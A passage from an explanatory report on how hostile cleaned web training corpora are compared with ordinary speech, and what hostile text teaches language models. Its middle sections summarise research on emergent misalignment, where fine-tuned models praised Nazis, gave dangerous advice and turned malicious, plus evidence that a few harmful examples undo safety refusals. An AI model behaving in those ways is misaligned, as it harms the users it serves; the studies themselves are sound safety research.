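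C4's makers also removed every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude searches. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that this reduced C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million (8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed pages were therefore, on average, more than three times as long as those that stayed.

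Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. If each comment has a 2% chance of containing one, a page with five comments has about a 10% chance of removal, and a page with 100 has an 87% chance. The list therefore tends to remove long discussions, including all their polite comments. The comment about the liar contains no listed word, so it would survive on a short page.

The list is also a poor guide to hostility. Only 31% of the pages it removed were largely sexual, and others were about medicine, law or politics. Using software that estimates a writer's dialect, Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. They point out that whether a word offends depends on who uses it and in what setting, so some of the removed text was probably friendly.

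A rude phrase in web text may reveal little about hostility. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched filtered German web text for "halt die Fresse", roughly "shut your face". The top matches included a joke encyclopedia, a page of sample translations and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. These pages aren't typical, because the search software favors pages that repeat a phrase, but a count of rude phrases would include them all.

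In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) targeted hostility more directly. They trained one classifier to detect hateful sentences and another to detect sexual ones, and removed sentences that scored above a cut-off. A strict cut-off removed 29–35% of the text, and a lenient one removed 5.5–7.3%. Small models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on tests, but the team chose the lenient cut-off because they needed trillions of tokens.

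Removing single sentences can make a conversation misleading. If a classifier removes "You are a liar" but keeps the reply "How dare you say that to me?", the remaining text shows someone angry for no apparent reason.

Soldaini and colleagues also removed Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters (about 85 words), comments with a score below three (upvotes minus downvotes), everything that moderators had deleted, and everything from 26,123 banned or sexual forums. Many insults are too short to pass the length rule. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, comments in the condition with the most trolling averaged 29 words. The remaining Reddit text makes up 89 billion of Dolma's 3,059 billion tokens, or 2.9%, and is probably much milder than Reddit itself.

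| Corpus | Main rules on offensive text | Model that selects pages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Remove any page with a listed word | None |
| FineWeb | Block adult sites by address | None, but FineWeb-Edu keeps only educational pages |
| DCLM | Reuse RefinedWeb's rules | Keeps pages that resemble a reference collection |
| Dolma | Remove hateful and sexual sentences | None |

### What the cleaned text consists of

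Comments make up a small part of cleaned web text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token corpus into 24 formats, after it had been filtered with RefinedWeb's rules and deduplicated. They had a large language model label a sample of pages and trained a small classifier to imitate its labels. They then measured how two popular filters would change the mix of formats.

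| Format | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Stories, poems and lyrics | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

About eleven twelfths of the text in the corpus comes from pages that are not mainly comments, so the corpus as a whole could be milder than offline talk even if every comment section were much nastier.

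The two filters have opposite effects on comments because they select for different qualities. Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a classifier to predict its ratings. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that scored at least 3, or 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. DCLM's filter favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. A discussion thread may resemble these conversations more than a product page does, which could explain why the filter raises the share of comment sections.

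Penedo and colleagues' tests also suggest that the educational filter removes a lot of rough talk. They trained small models on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and measured how well each predicted text from various sources. The models trained on FineWeb were generally better at predicting text from Reddit, 4chan and Gab, the last two of which are known for abusive posts.

Neither filter measures hostility, so we don't know whether the comments they keep are milder than those they remove. DCLM's filter could also bring in hostility from stories, poems and lyrics, because it nearly triples their combined share. Ghosh and colleagues' annotators found toxic speech about five times as often in a sitcom as in phone calls, and novels often have hostile characters too.

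The 8.3% figure excludes some comments. Wettig and colleagues labeled each page only by its most prominent format, so a news article with thirty comments underneath usually counts as a news article. News articles and personal blogs together make up 31.9% of the text. If a tenth of that text were readers' comments, the total share of comments would be about 11.5%.

### How many pages are harmful

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) had GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They asked it to distinguish pages that promote or inflict harm from pages that only discuss it, such as a history of riots. It labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as harmful, 2.11% of the C4 pages and 3.9% of the FineWeb pages.

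| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Harmful: self-harm, including extreme diets | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Harmful: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Harmful: misinformation and bias | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Harmful: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Discusses hate or violence without promoting it | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

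Most of this harmful text is not hostile. More than half of the harmful pages in Common Crawl were sexual, and the largest group in FineWeb concerned self-harm. Only the hate and violence row comes close to measuring hostility, and it accounts for less than a tenth of the harmful pages in FineWeb.

Cleaning did not reduce the share of hateful pages. It may have raised it slightly, from 0.2% to 0.3%, though rounding could account for most of that difference. Mendu and colleagues write that C4 and FineWeb filter out pages with hateful or sexual keywords, but the C4 rules that Penedo and colleagues adopted for FineWeb do not include the word list. Cleaning did remove many shopping pages, which raises the share of everything else.

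Filtering Common Crawl to produce FineWeb roughly tripled the share of pages that discuss hate or violence, from 1.2% to 3.5%. FineWeb contains about twelve pages that discuss hatred or violence for every one that promotes it. A model trained on FineWeb would therefore be exposed to far more writing about cruelty than writing by cruel people, much as people hear about more immoral acts than they experience.

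The figures for hate and violence are also the least reliable of the five. Mendu and colleagues tested the labelling on 491 pages that experts had judged, including 43 that promoted hate or violence. Of the pages it flagged for hate or violence, 27% were false alarms (precision 0.73), and it missed 39% of the pages it should have flagged (recall 0.61). It often mislabelled pages that report hateful remarks as pages that endorse them.

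We can't use these two numbers to correct the 0.3% exactly. They imply about ten false alarms among the other 448 test pages, a rate of roughly 2%. At that rate, GPT-4o would have wrongly flagged about 2% of FineWeb's pages as hateful, but it flagged only 0.3% in total. The test pages must have been harder to judge than ordinary ones, so we don't know GPT-4o's precision on ordinary pages. If every page it flagged was hateful and it missed 39% of hateful pages, the real share would be about 0.5%. If many of the flagged pages were news reports, the real share could be well below 0.3%.

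A 2021 study by Luccioni and Viviano gave a much higher figure. They found that 2–6% of Common Crawl's pages contain hate speech, according to Altemir Marinas and colleagues. The figures may not conflict, because a long page can contain one hateful passage without promoting hatred overall. Luccioni and Viviano also relied on keywords, according to Mendu and colleagues, so they probably counted some pages like the one selling the mug.

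The higher figure would still imply only a small share of hostile words. If each of these pages has 400 words, 20 of them in a hateful passage, then hateful passages make up 5% of the words on these pages. Since these pages are 2–6% of the total, hateful passages would make up 0.1–0.3% of all words.

### An estimate for comments

We can estimate how much of a corpus is hostile comments by multiplying the share of its text that comes from comments by the share of comments that are toxic. In Kumar and colleagues' Reddit data, between 0.8% and 3.9% of comments were toxic, depending on the cut-off. If comments make up 8.3% of cleaned web text, toxic comments would make up 0.07–0.32% of that text.

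| Text | Comment share | If 0.8% of comments are toxic | If 3.9% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| After FineWeb-Edu's filter | 4.4% | 0.04% | 0.17% |
| Cleaned web text | 8.3% | 0.07% | 0.32% |
| After DCLM's filter | 12.4% | 0.10% | 0.48% |

This estimate assumes that toxic comments are as long as other comments and that cleaning removes the same proportion of each. If toxic comments are shorter, their true share is lower. The higher rate is probably too high for Reddit, because most of the lower-scoring comments that Kumar and colleagues checked by hand were harmless. But the estimate leaves out comments under news articles and blog posts.

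It also assumes that comments elsewhere on the web are as toxic as those on Reddit, which is doubtful. GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code, seems much milder. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) found toxic language in 946 of 124,757 discussions that began between January 2024 and January 2025. A language model classified the discussions first, and people then checked the 1.5% it was most likely to have got wrong.

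Rahman and colleagues found toxicity in 0.76% of GitHub discussions, and Kumar and colleagues found it in 0.8% of Reddit comments. These rates aren't directly comparable because a discussion can contain several comments. If GitHub discussions averaged four comments and each toxic discussion contained one toxic comment, 0.19% of comments would be toxic. At that rate, toxic comments would make up about 0.02% of cleaned web text.

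GitHub as a whole may be less polite than this sample, because Rahman and colleagues chose 340 popular projects that had a code of conduct or had locked at least one discussion, both signs of active moderation. Programmers also have a practical reason to stay polite, since they want someone to fix their bug. Unmoderated forums are probably more hostile than Reddit, but nobody seems to have measured the average hostility of all the comment sections in a corpus.

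### Estimating the skew ratio

The skew ratio is H, the hostile share of the corpus, divided by h, the hostile share of offline talk. Recordings of conversation suggest that h is about 0.2%. The 0.07–0.32% for toxic comments can't be compared directly with h, because it counts every word of a toxic comment. If only a quarter of those words were hostile, the figure would fall to 0.02–0.08%. Hostile words in comments therefore make up between 0.02% and 0.32% of the corpus.

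Pages that promote hate or violence add to this. They are about 0.3% of the pages in C4 and FineWeb. If they are of average length and between a tenth and all of their words are hostile, they add between 0.03% and 0.3%. H is then between 0.05% and about 0.6%, and the skew ratio is between 0.25 and 3. (Hateful forum pages count twice in this sum, so the upper figure is slightly too high.)

The recordings are consistent with values of h from 0.1% to 0.9%, which would widen the range for the skew ratio to between about 0.05 and 6. The estimate leaves out insults in novels, song lyrics and news quotations, because nobody seems to have counted them on a comparable scale.

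The earlier estimates of D and S make the upper end less likely. If D and S are each at most 2, online text is at most four times as hostile as offline talk, or 0.8% hostile. Hostile comments would then make up no more than 0.07% of the corpus, and the skew ratio could not exceed about 1.8. This limit depends on those two estimates, but it fits the other evidence. The best guess is that cleaned web text is about as hostile as ordinary talk, and it could easily be milder.

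| Quantity | Rough estimate | Largest unknown |
|---|---|---|
| D, the change when people go online | 1 to 2 | How the same people speak offline and write online |
| S, the effect of who writes most | 0.5 to 2 | How hostile silent people would be if they wrote |
| C, the effect of crawling and cleaning | 0.1 to 1.6 | Private messages, and what AI companies keep |
| Skew ratio, H/h | 0.25 to 3 | The hostile share of offline talk |

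The table's estimate of C uses public comments in place of all online writing, because researchers can't read most private messages. If private messages are milder than public comments, C is higher than the table's estimate and D × S is lower by the same factor, so the skew ratio doesn't change. C is probably below 1, mainly because most of a corpus is blogs, articles and other text that people don't write while arguing.

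Multiplying the ranges for D, S and C gives anything from 0.05 to 6.4, so it is more informative to compare the corpus directly with speech, which doesn't require those values. Researchers could do this much better than the rough calculation here by having the same people rate passages from a public corpus, such as FineWeb or C4, and from public transcripts of recorded conversations.

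## What a language model learns from hostile text

If 0.2% of a corpus the size of FineWeb is hostile, a model trained on it processes about 30 billion tokens of hostile text, even though the corpus is no more hostile than ordinary talk. How much of this hostility shows up in the model's behaviour depends on what training rewards.

### Tokens count, authors do not

During pre-training, the software adjusts the model's weights to reduce one number, the average penalty over the N tokens of the corpus:

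L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Nothing in the formula refers to who wrote a token. Grouping the tokens by author gives the same number in another form:

L = Σ (n_a / N) × L_a

Here n_a is the number of tokens author a wrote, and L_a is the average penalty on them. A thousand comments by one person therefore count exactly as much as single comments of the same length by a thousand people. The factor S describes this same weighting, so prolific writers affect what the model learns in the same way they affect the text.

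Human readers can adjust for where a text comes from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Tim doesn't cook anymore", which people recognise as a joke about Apple's Tim Cook. Standard training gives each token of the joke the same weight as each token of a biography of him.

Every token has equal weight in the average loss, but surprising tokens change the model more. The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The push from an insult predicted at 90% is a ninth as large as from one predicted at 10%. Someone who posts the same insult a thousand times will probably change a model less than a thousand people who each write their own.

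### What hostile text teaches about other text

The probability in the formula depends on the preceding tokens, so a model learns what tends to follow in a given context. In the earlier example, "fool" followed 30 of the 1,000 occurrences of "you are such a". Suppose that 200 of those occurrences are in angry threads, where "fool" follows 28 times, and 800 are elsewhere, where it follows twice. A model that can distinguish the two settings predicts best by giving "fool" a probability of 14% in angry threads and 0.25% elsewhere. If the corpus had twice as many angry threads, the overall frequency of "fool" would rise from 3% to 4.8%, but the best prediction in each setting would stay the same.

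On this view, hostile forums mainly teach a model how hostile forums sound, and the model uses little of this when continuing the first page of a dishwasher manual. The hostile share of the corpus matters most when the context doesn't indicate the setting, because the model's best prediction of what kind of page it is continuing then depends on the mix of pages in the corpus.

Early tests of toxic output support this view. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) provides 100,000 sentence beginnings for testing how readily a model continues with toxic text. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the beginnings. But even a mild beginning was very likely to produce at least one toxic continuation if researchers sampled enough of them. These findings are compatible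 because even if only 2% of continuations are toxic, a set of 25 will contain at least one toxic continuation about 40% of the time.

Gao and colleagues changed the context directly. They trained two models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens from DCLM. One received ordinary text, while the other received text with each page's web address above it for the first 90% of training. Each model then wrote 4,096 passages, either with no prompt or after English Wikipedia's web address. The address made both models' text less toxic. The effect was larger in the model trained with addresses, but the result for the ordinary model is more relevant because it shows that a model can link a source with a tone without special training.

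The address of 4chan also lowered the address-trained model's scores on four sets of quiz questions, by between 0.6 and 2.9 percentage points. Each set had about 1,000 questions, so chance could explain some of the drop. If the drop is real, the model learned how rude 4chan posts are and also that they are a poor guide to the right answer.

### Whether bad examples can change a model's character

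The main evidence for a rival view comes from fine-tuning finished models on narrow sets of examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then answered unrelated questions by praising Nazis, giving dangerous medical advice and calling for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If hostile posts had the same effect, they would influence a model even in contexts that don't resemble hostile forums.

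In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into millions of features. After they trained the model on bad advice about health, law or car repairs, one feature, called the "toxic persona", became more active. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed them. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. This suggests that a model learns many characters in pre-training, and that a little bad advice later shifts the assistant toward one of the villains. *Persona-Model Collapse* adds that such training may damage a model's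 ability to keep its characters distinct.

A model trained to write bad code can become generally malicious, which is odd because the training didn't require it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers a partial explanation. It reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that training on bad examples changes a model's whole character. They measured how far 822 test prompts were from the bad training examples in the original model's internal activity. The retrained model's answers tended to be less evil for more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Rewriting advice as code and code as advice, with the same content, cut the rate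 of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If the model had simply turned evil, distance and format should have mattered less.

The experiments most like training on a real corpus mix bad examples with good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, less than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the instructions asked for answers laid out like code, 22.3% were misaligned with only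 20% insecure code in the mixture.

Both views seem partly right. The misbehaviour was worse and more varied than anything in the training examples, as one would expect if the model had learned a character. But the character appeared mainly in settings that resembled those examples. Web text mixes hostile posts with far more harmless text than any of these experiments did, so a model trained on it should learn to be hostile mainly in contexts like those of the hostile posts.

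Models also differ widely in how easily their character shifts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. On average, abusive content rose by 64% of the largest possible increase in Ministral-3-14B, 5% in Gemma-4-31B and zero in Qwen3.8-27B. This does not prove that newer models are immune, although the last two are the newest of the eight. Deception rose by 42.5% of the possible increase in the same Gemma model, and the training method may have barely affected Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design. Domingues and colleagues consider why the effects of narrow training spread at all to be an open question.

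Insecure code and poisonous recipes also differ from an angry forum post because they show an assistant harming the person it is supposed to help, rather than one stranger insulting another. Wang and colleagues found that data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the retrained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

A small, informal experiment, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, separated rude language from harmful intent. The experimenter fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on about 2,000 factual answers rewritten to include a lot of swearing, after screening out any that were hostile to the reader. The model became crude and somewhat less coherent, and sometimes insulted users. But the experimenter judged only a minority of the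 75 worst-rated answers to be clearly malicious, and thought they all sounded like a person who swears a lot. The automated grader had penalised harmless answers for their language even when told not to. Some reported changes in a model's character may therefore partly reflect crude language.

### Removing toxic text, and adding it

Researchers can also test the effects of hostile text by changing the pre-training corpus. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models on C4 and on the Pile, another large corpus, with and without filters. Removing toxic text made a model less likely to write such text, but also worse at recognising it. More surprisingly, filtering for quality made the models worse at recognising toxicity and more likely to produce it. One possible reason is that quality filters, like the cleaning that produced FineWeb, remove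 a lot of bland text.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead. They trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 (about 20 billion tokens) plus posts from 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the mixture. They trained each version twice, with different random starting points. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, had them continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of benign and toxic statements, many of the toxic ones about minorities, and scored the results with Perspective.

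| Toxicity score on ToxiGen prompts (0 to 100) | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| With an instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| With weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely. Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes, moving that activity away from the pattern associated with toxic text.

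Adding 4chan posts to the training corpus made the base model more toxic. But after each method of reducing toxicity was applied, the model trained with 4chan posts was less toxic than the one trained without them. The difference was small for supervised fine-tuning and large for preference optimisation and steering. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, preference optimisation lowered the toxicity score to 13.0 for the model trained with 4chan posts and 29.7 for the one trained without them.

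Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so steering the model away from toxicity disturbs those ideas too. With more examples, they expect the representation to become more distinct and easier to suppress. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic statements from the internal activity of two models, one trained with no 4chan data and one with 25%. Classifiers for the second model were more accurate, but only by about one percentage point on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was more noticeable in the parts of the model where classifiers were most accurate, which are the parts that steering changes.

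More toxic text is not always better. With 20% 4chan text, the ToxiGen score after preference optimisation was 29.3, slightly worse than with 10%. Strong steering brought the 10% model's score down to 2.6 but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. These results come from only two runs of each small model, so the best share for a large commercial model could be quite different.

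The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much hostile text it takes to change a base model. If about 0.2% of C4 is hostile, and only a tenth of the words on 4chan are, the 10% mixture was about 1.2% hostile, six times as much as C4. The base model's toxicity score rose by only a fifth on ToxiGen and about a half on RealToxicityPrompts. A corpus with twice the hostility of ordinary talk would probably raise the scores much less. This reasoning doesn't extend to a corpus with no hostile text, because even the "clean" corpus contained some, and the first few examples may matter more than later ones.

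### Training a finished model on social media

Hostile text could affect a model more if it comes at the end of training rather than before trillions of other tokens. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, gave four finished models another round of next-token training on tweets. Their "junk" tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while the control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no likes, replies or shares. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers then gave all the models the same brief training to act as assistants and tested them with multiple-choice questions about how they would act in various situations.

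| Llama 3 8B's score (0 to 100) | No tweets | Control tweets | Junk tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

Half of the alarming increase in the psychopathy score came from long tweets that nobody had liked. The scores also rise and fall as the share of junk increases, which should not happen if they measure a real trait that grows with the amount of junk. A mixture of half junk and half control tweets scored 29.4, lower than control tweets alone. When the researchers instead used a language model to pick junk by its sensational style, pure junk scored 46.1, but a mixture with 80% junk scored only 9.3.

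Xing and colleagues also chose the tweets for length and popularity, not hostility. Popular tweets may well be angrier, since Milli and colleagues found more animosity in the tweets that Twitter's ranking selected, but this experiment can't separate the effects of anger from those of brevity. The damage was more consistent in reasoning and long-text tasks, where models trained on short posts tended to answer without working through the problem.

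*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) supports the suspicion that further training does some of the harm whatever the text. The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on posts from Moltbook, a site like Reddit where AI agents write the posts. As a control, they used the same number of posts from Reddit. The original model scored 36.6% on a test of truthfulness. It scored about 21% after training on Reddit posts and between 19% and 23% after training on the agents' posts. A separate rating of how well the model's answers fitted human values started at 93 out of 100. After light, medium and heavy training on Reddit posts, it was 92.5, 75 (give or take about 17 points) and 87 respectively. The human posts did not clearly do more damage than the agents' posts, which were far less angry than one would expect of a social network.

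### What survives post-training

Early training matters to most users only to the extent that it persists in the assistant. The best evidence that some of it does comes from text about AI rather than hostile posts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text. For some models, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems behave well or badly. The researchers then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between a good action and a bad one.

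Without the extra documents, the base model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Stories of bad AIs raised this to 51%, and stories of good AIs lowered it to 9%. The increase is weak evidence of bad character, since a model that chose at random would score 50%. It also disappeared on questions about situations the stories did not cover, where the base model and the model trained on stories of bad AIs both scored 40%. The benefit of the good stories carried over to those questions.

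All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model without extra documents still chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model with the good stories chose it 9% of the time. The model with the bad stories also ended up better than the model without extra documents. Citing Li and colleagues' work with 4chan, Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

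The order of training also matters. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied only the last 500 million tokens of pre-training for a partly trained model with a billion parameters. One version received ordinary web text. Another received "safety text", made up of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. Preference optimisation for general helpfulness then reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web version and 24.0 in the safety version.

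The protection appeared only when the safety text came last, and it almost disappeared when the 500 million tokens were only a few hundredths of a percent of the training before them. Hostile comments in a normal corpus are scattered throughout pre-training, so they are less likely to have this kind of effect than text concentrated at the end. The safety text made the model's refusals more durable even though it was full of harmful material. The context around harmful text, such as criticism of it, may therefore matter as much as the amount.

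### A capacity, a tone or a disposition

Language models learn to produce hostility from their training text. A base model can continue a vicious thread in the same tone, and post-training mostly makes this ability harder to elicit. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that as few as ten harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that models tend to revert toward their pre-training behaviour under further training. Repairs can be similarly superficial. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless samples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, as measured by general questions. But Dubiński and colleagues still found some misalignment after training on 10,000 samples of polite chat when they asked for answers that looked like code. The capacity for hostility is also useful, because a model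 must be able to recognise abuse to help moderators remove it.

The corpus affects a base model's default tone, but context affects it more, and post-training can largely replace it. Brach and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on more than 200,000 posts from Moltbook, a site for AI agents that looks like Reddit. Apart from neutral posts, curiosity was the most common main emotion, at 10.4%, while anger was the main emotion in only 63 posts, or 0.03%. The models behind these agents had almost certainly trained on angry threads, and a site like Reddit should lead them to write like Reddit users if any site would. Human operators prompted many of the posts, so the figure doesn't show how the agents would write without human prompting. Still, it counts against the idea that assistants take their everyday tone from the web's worst arguments.

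There is little evidence that ordinary hostile posts give a model a hostile disposition, meaning a readiness to hurt people in settings unrelated to hostile forums. Models can acquire something like one from concentrated examples of harmful assistant behaviour, but diluting the examples mostly confines the effect to similar contexts. Tweets, even dull ones, shifted the answers of finished models erratically. In the one experiment that added a large amount of abuse to pre-training, the model became easier to make polite. That model was tiny by commercial standards, and toxicity scores would miss subtler ill will. But on present evidence, a corpus somewhat more hostile than people are would make a model slightly better at producing hostility and not much more inclined to do so.

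## Whether models picture people as meaner than they are

A model that never insults anyone could still predict that people will behave badly. If someone asks whether to lend a neighbour a ladder, for example, it might politely warn that the neighbour won't return it. Unrepresentative text should affect such predictions most directly, because pre-training teaches a model to match what people write about one another, which can differ from what they do.

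Suppose 100 tenants move out and 80 get their deposits back. If 5% of those 80 and 60% of the other 20 write about it online, the web gains 4 happy stories and 12 angry ones. Even if every story is true and politely written, a model that matched this text perfectly would predict that landlords keep the deposit 75% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

### Predictions of generosity

Economic games are a good test of how models picture people because researchers have recorded the choices of many thousands of players. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator experiments in 12 countries and asked how 1,000 people in each country would choose.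 In the 94 standard games, GPT-4 overestimated people's generosity.

| Standard dictator game | What people did | What GPT-4 predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average share given away | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| People who gave nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| People who gave half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| People who gave everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 overestimated how much people would give in 74 of the 94 games. Its errors were larger when players could only give everything or nothing. When the instructions described giving as a "boost" to the other player, 5% of people gave, but GPT-4 predicted 36.8%. In games where players could also take the other person's money, they took some on average, but GPT-4 predicted they would give.

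In *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) found that GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, also underestimated people's self-interest, which they call an "optimistic bias". If hostile web text had biased these models against people, one would expect them to overestimate self-interest.

Newer models seem to be more accurate. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 from July 2026, on nine roles in economic games. They measured error as the average distance the predicted choices would have to move, on a 0-to-100 scale, to match the real ones. When a model had to describe how a whole population would play, the average error was 5.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5 for GPT 5.6 Sol and 8.9 for Claude Opus 5.

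This measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the models overpredicted or underpredicted kindness. But it is never smaller than the gap between the predicted average and the real one. Across the nine roles, these three models' predictions of average behaviour were therefore off by at most about 5 to 9 points, whereas GPT-4 was off by 12 in the dictator game. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ, and two of the nine roles, in a gamble and a number-guessing contest, don't involve kindness.

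The same models did much worse when they had to play the games themselves. In the dictator game, all nine commercial models had the same error, 25.8 points, which suggests that each gave the same answer every time. That answer was most likely an even split, although always giving nothing could produce a similar error. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that such uniformity can look realistic, because a model that always picked the most common human choice would score as more "human-like" than a random human on one popular measure.

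### Why a model's own play is weak evidence

Much of the research on models in economic games measures how they play rather than how they expect people to play. A model could give away half its money while predicting that people would keep all of theirs. Models also differ so much that an average would mean little. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models and found four consistently more generous than people, two consistently less generous, and four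 that varied with the amount of money.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had groups of identical models play a public goods game, in which each player chooses how much to put into a pool that benefits everyone. In the first round, 8 of 11 models contributed about as much as people do. None matched what people contribute by the end, after they have watched others hold back for several rounds. Models' play can also depend on trivial details. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, which suggests that its choices did not reflect a stable belief about human nature.

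The trust game is more informative. One player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to return, so the sender's choice depends partly on how much they trust the other player. When Huang and colleagues' nine commercial models played the sender, their errors ranged from 7 points for GPT 5.6 Terra to 58 for Gemini 3.1 Flash, again with no direction given. The receiver's choice shows only how trustworthy the receiver is, which is what *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) set out to measure in models.

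Researchers have also asked models how much they would trust a particular person. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that the models' answers depended on how competent, kind and honest the person seemed. This shows what raises or lowers a model's trust, but a model could respond sensibly to all three traits and still trust everyone too little.

Tests of everyday honesty and helping would address the question more directly, but there seem to be no published ones that compare a model's predictions with measured rates. The lost-wallet experiment would suit this well, since its researchers also recorded what people predicted. However, a recent model was probably trained on the results, so a fair test would require running the experiment again.

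### Imitations of social media users

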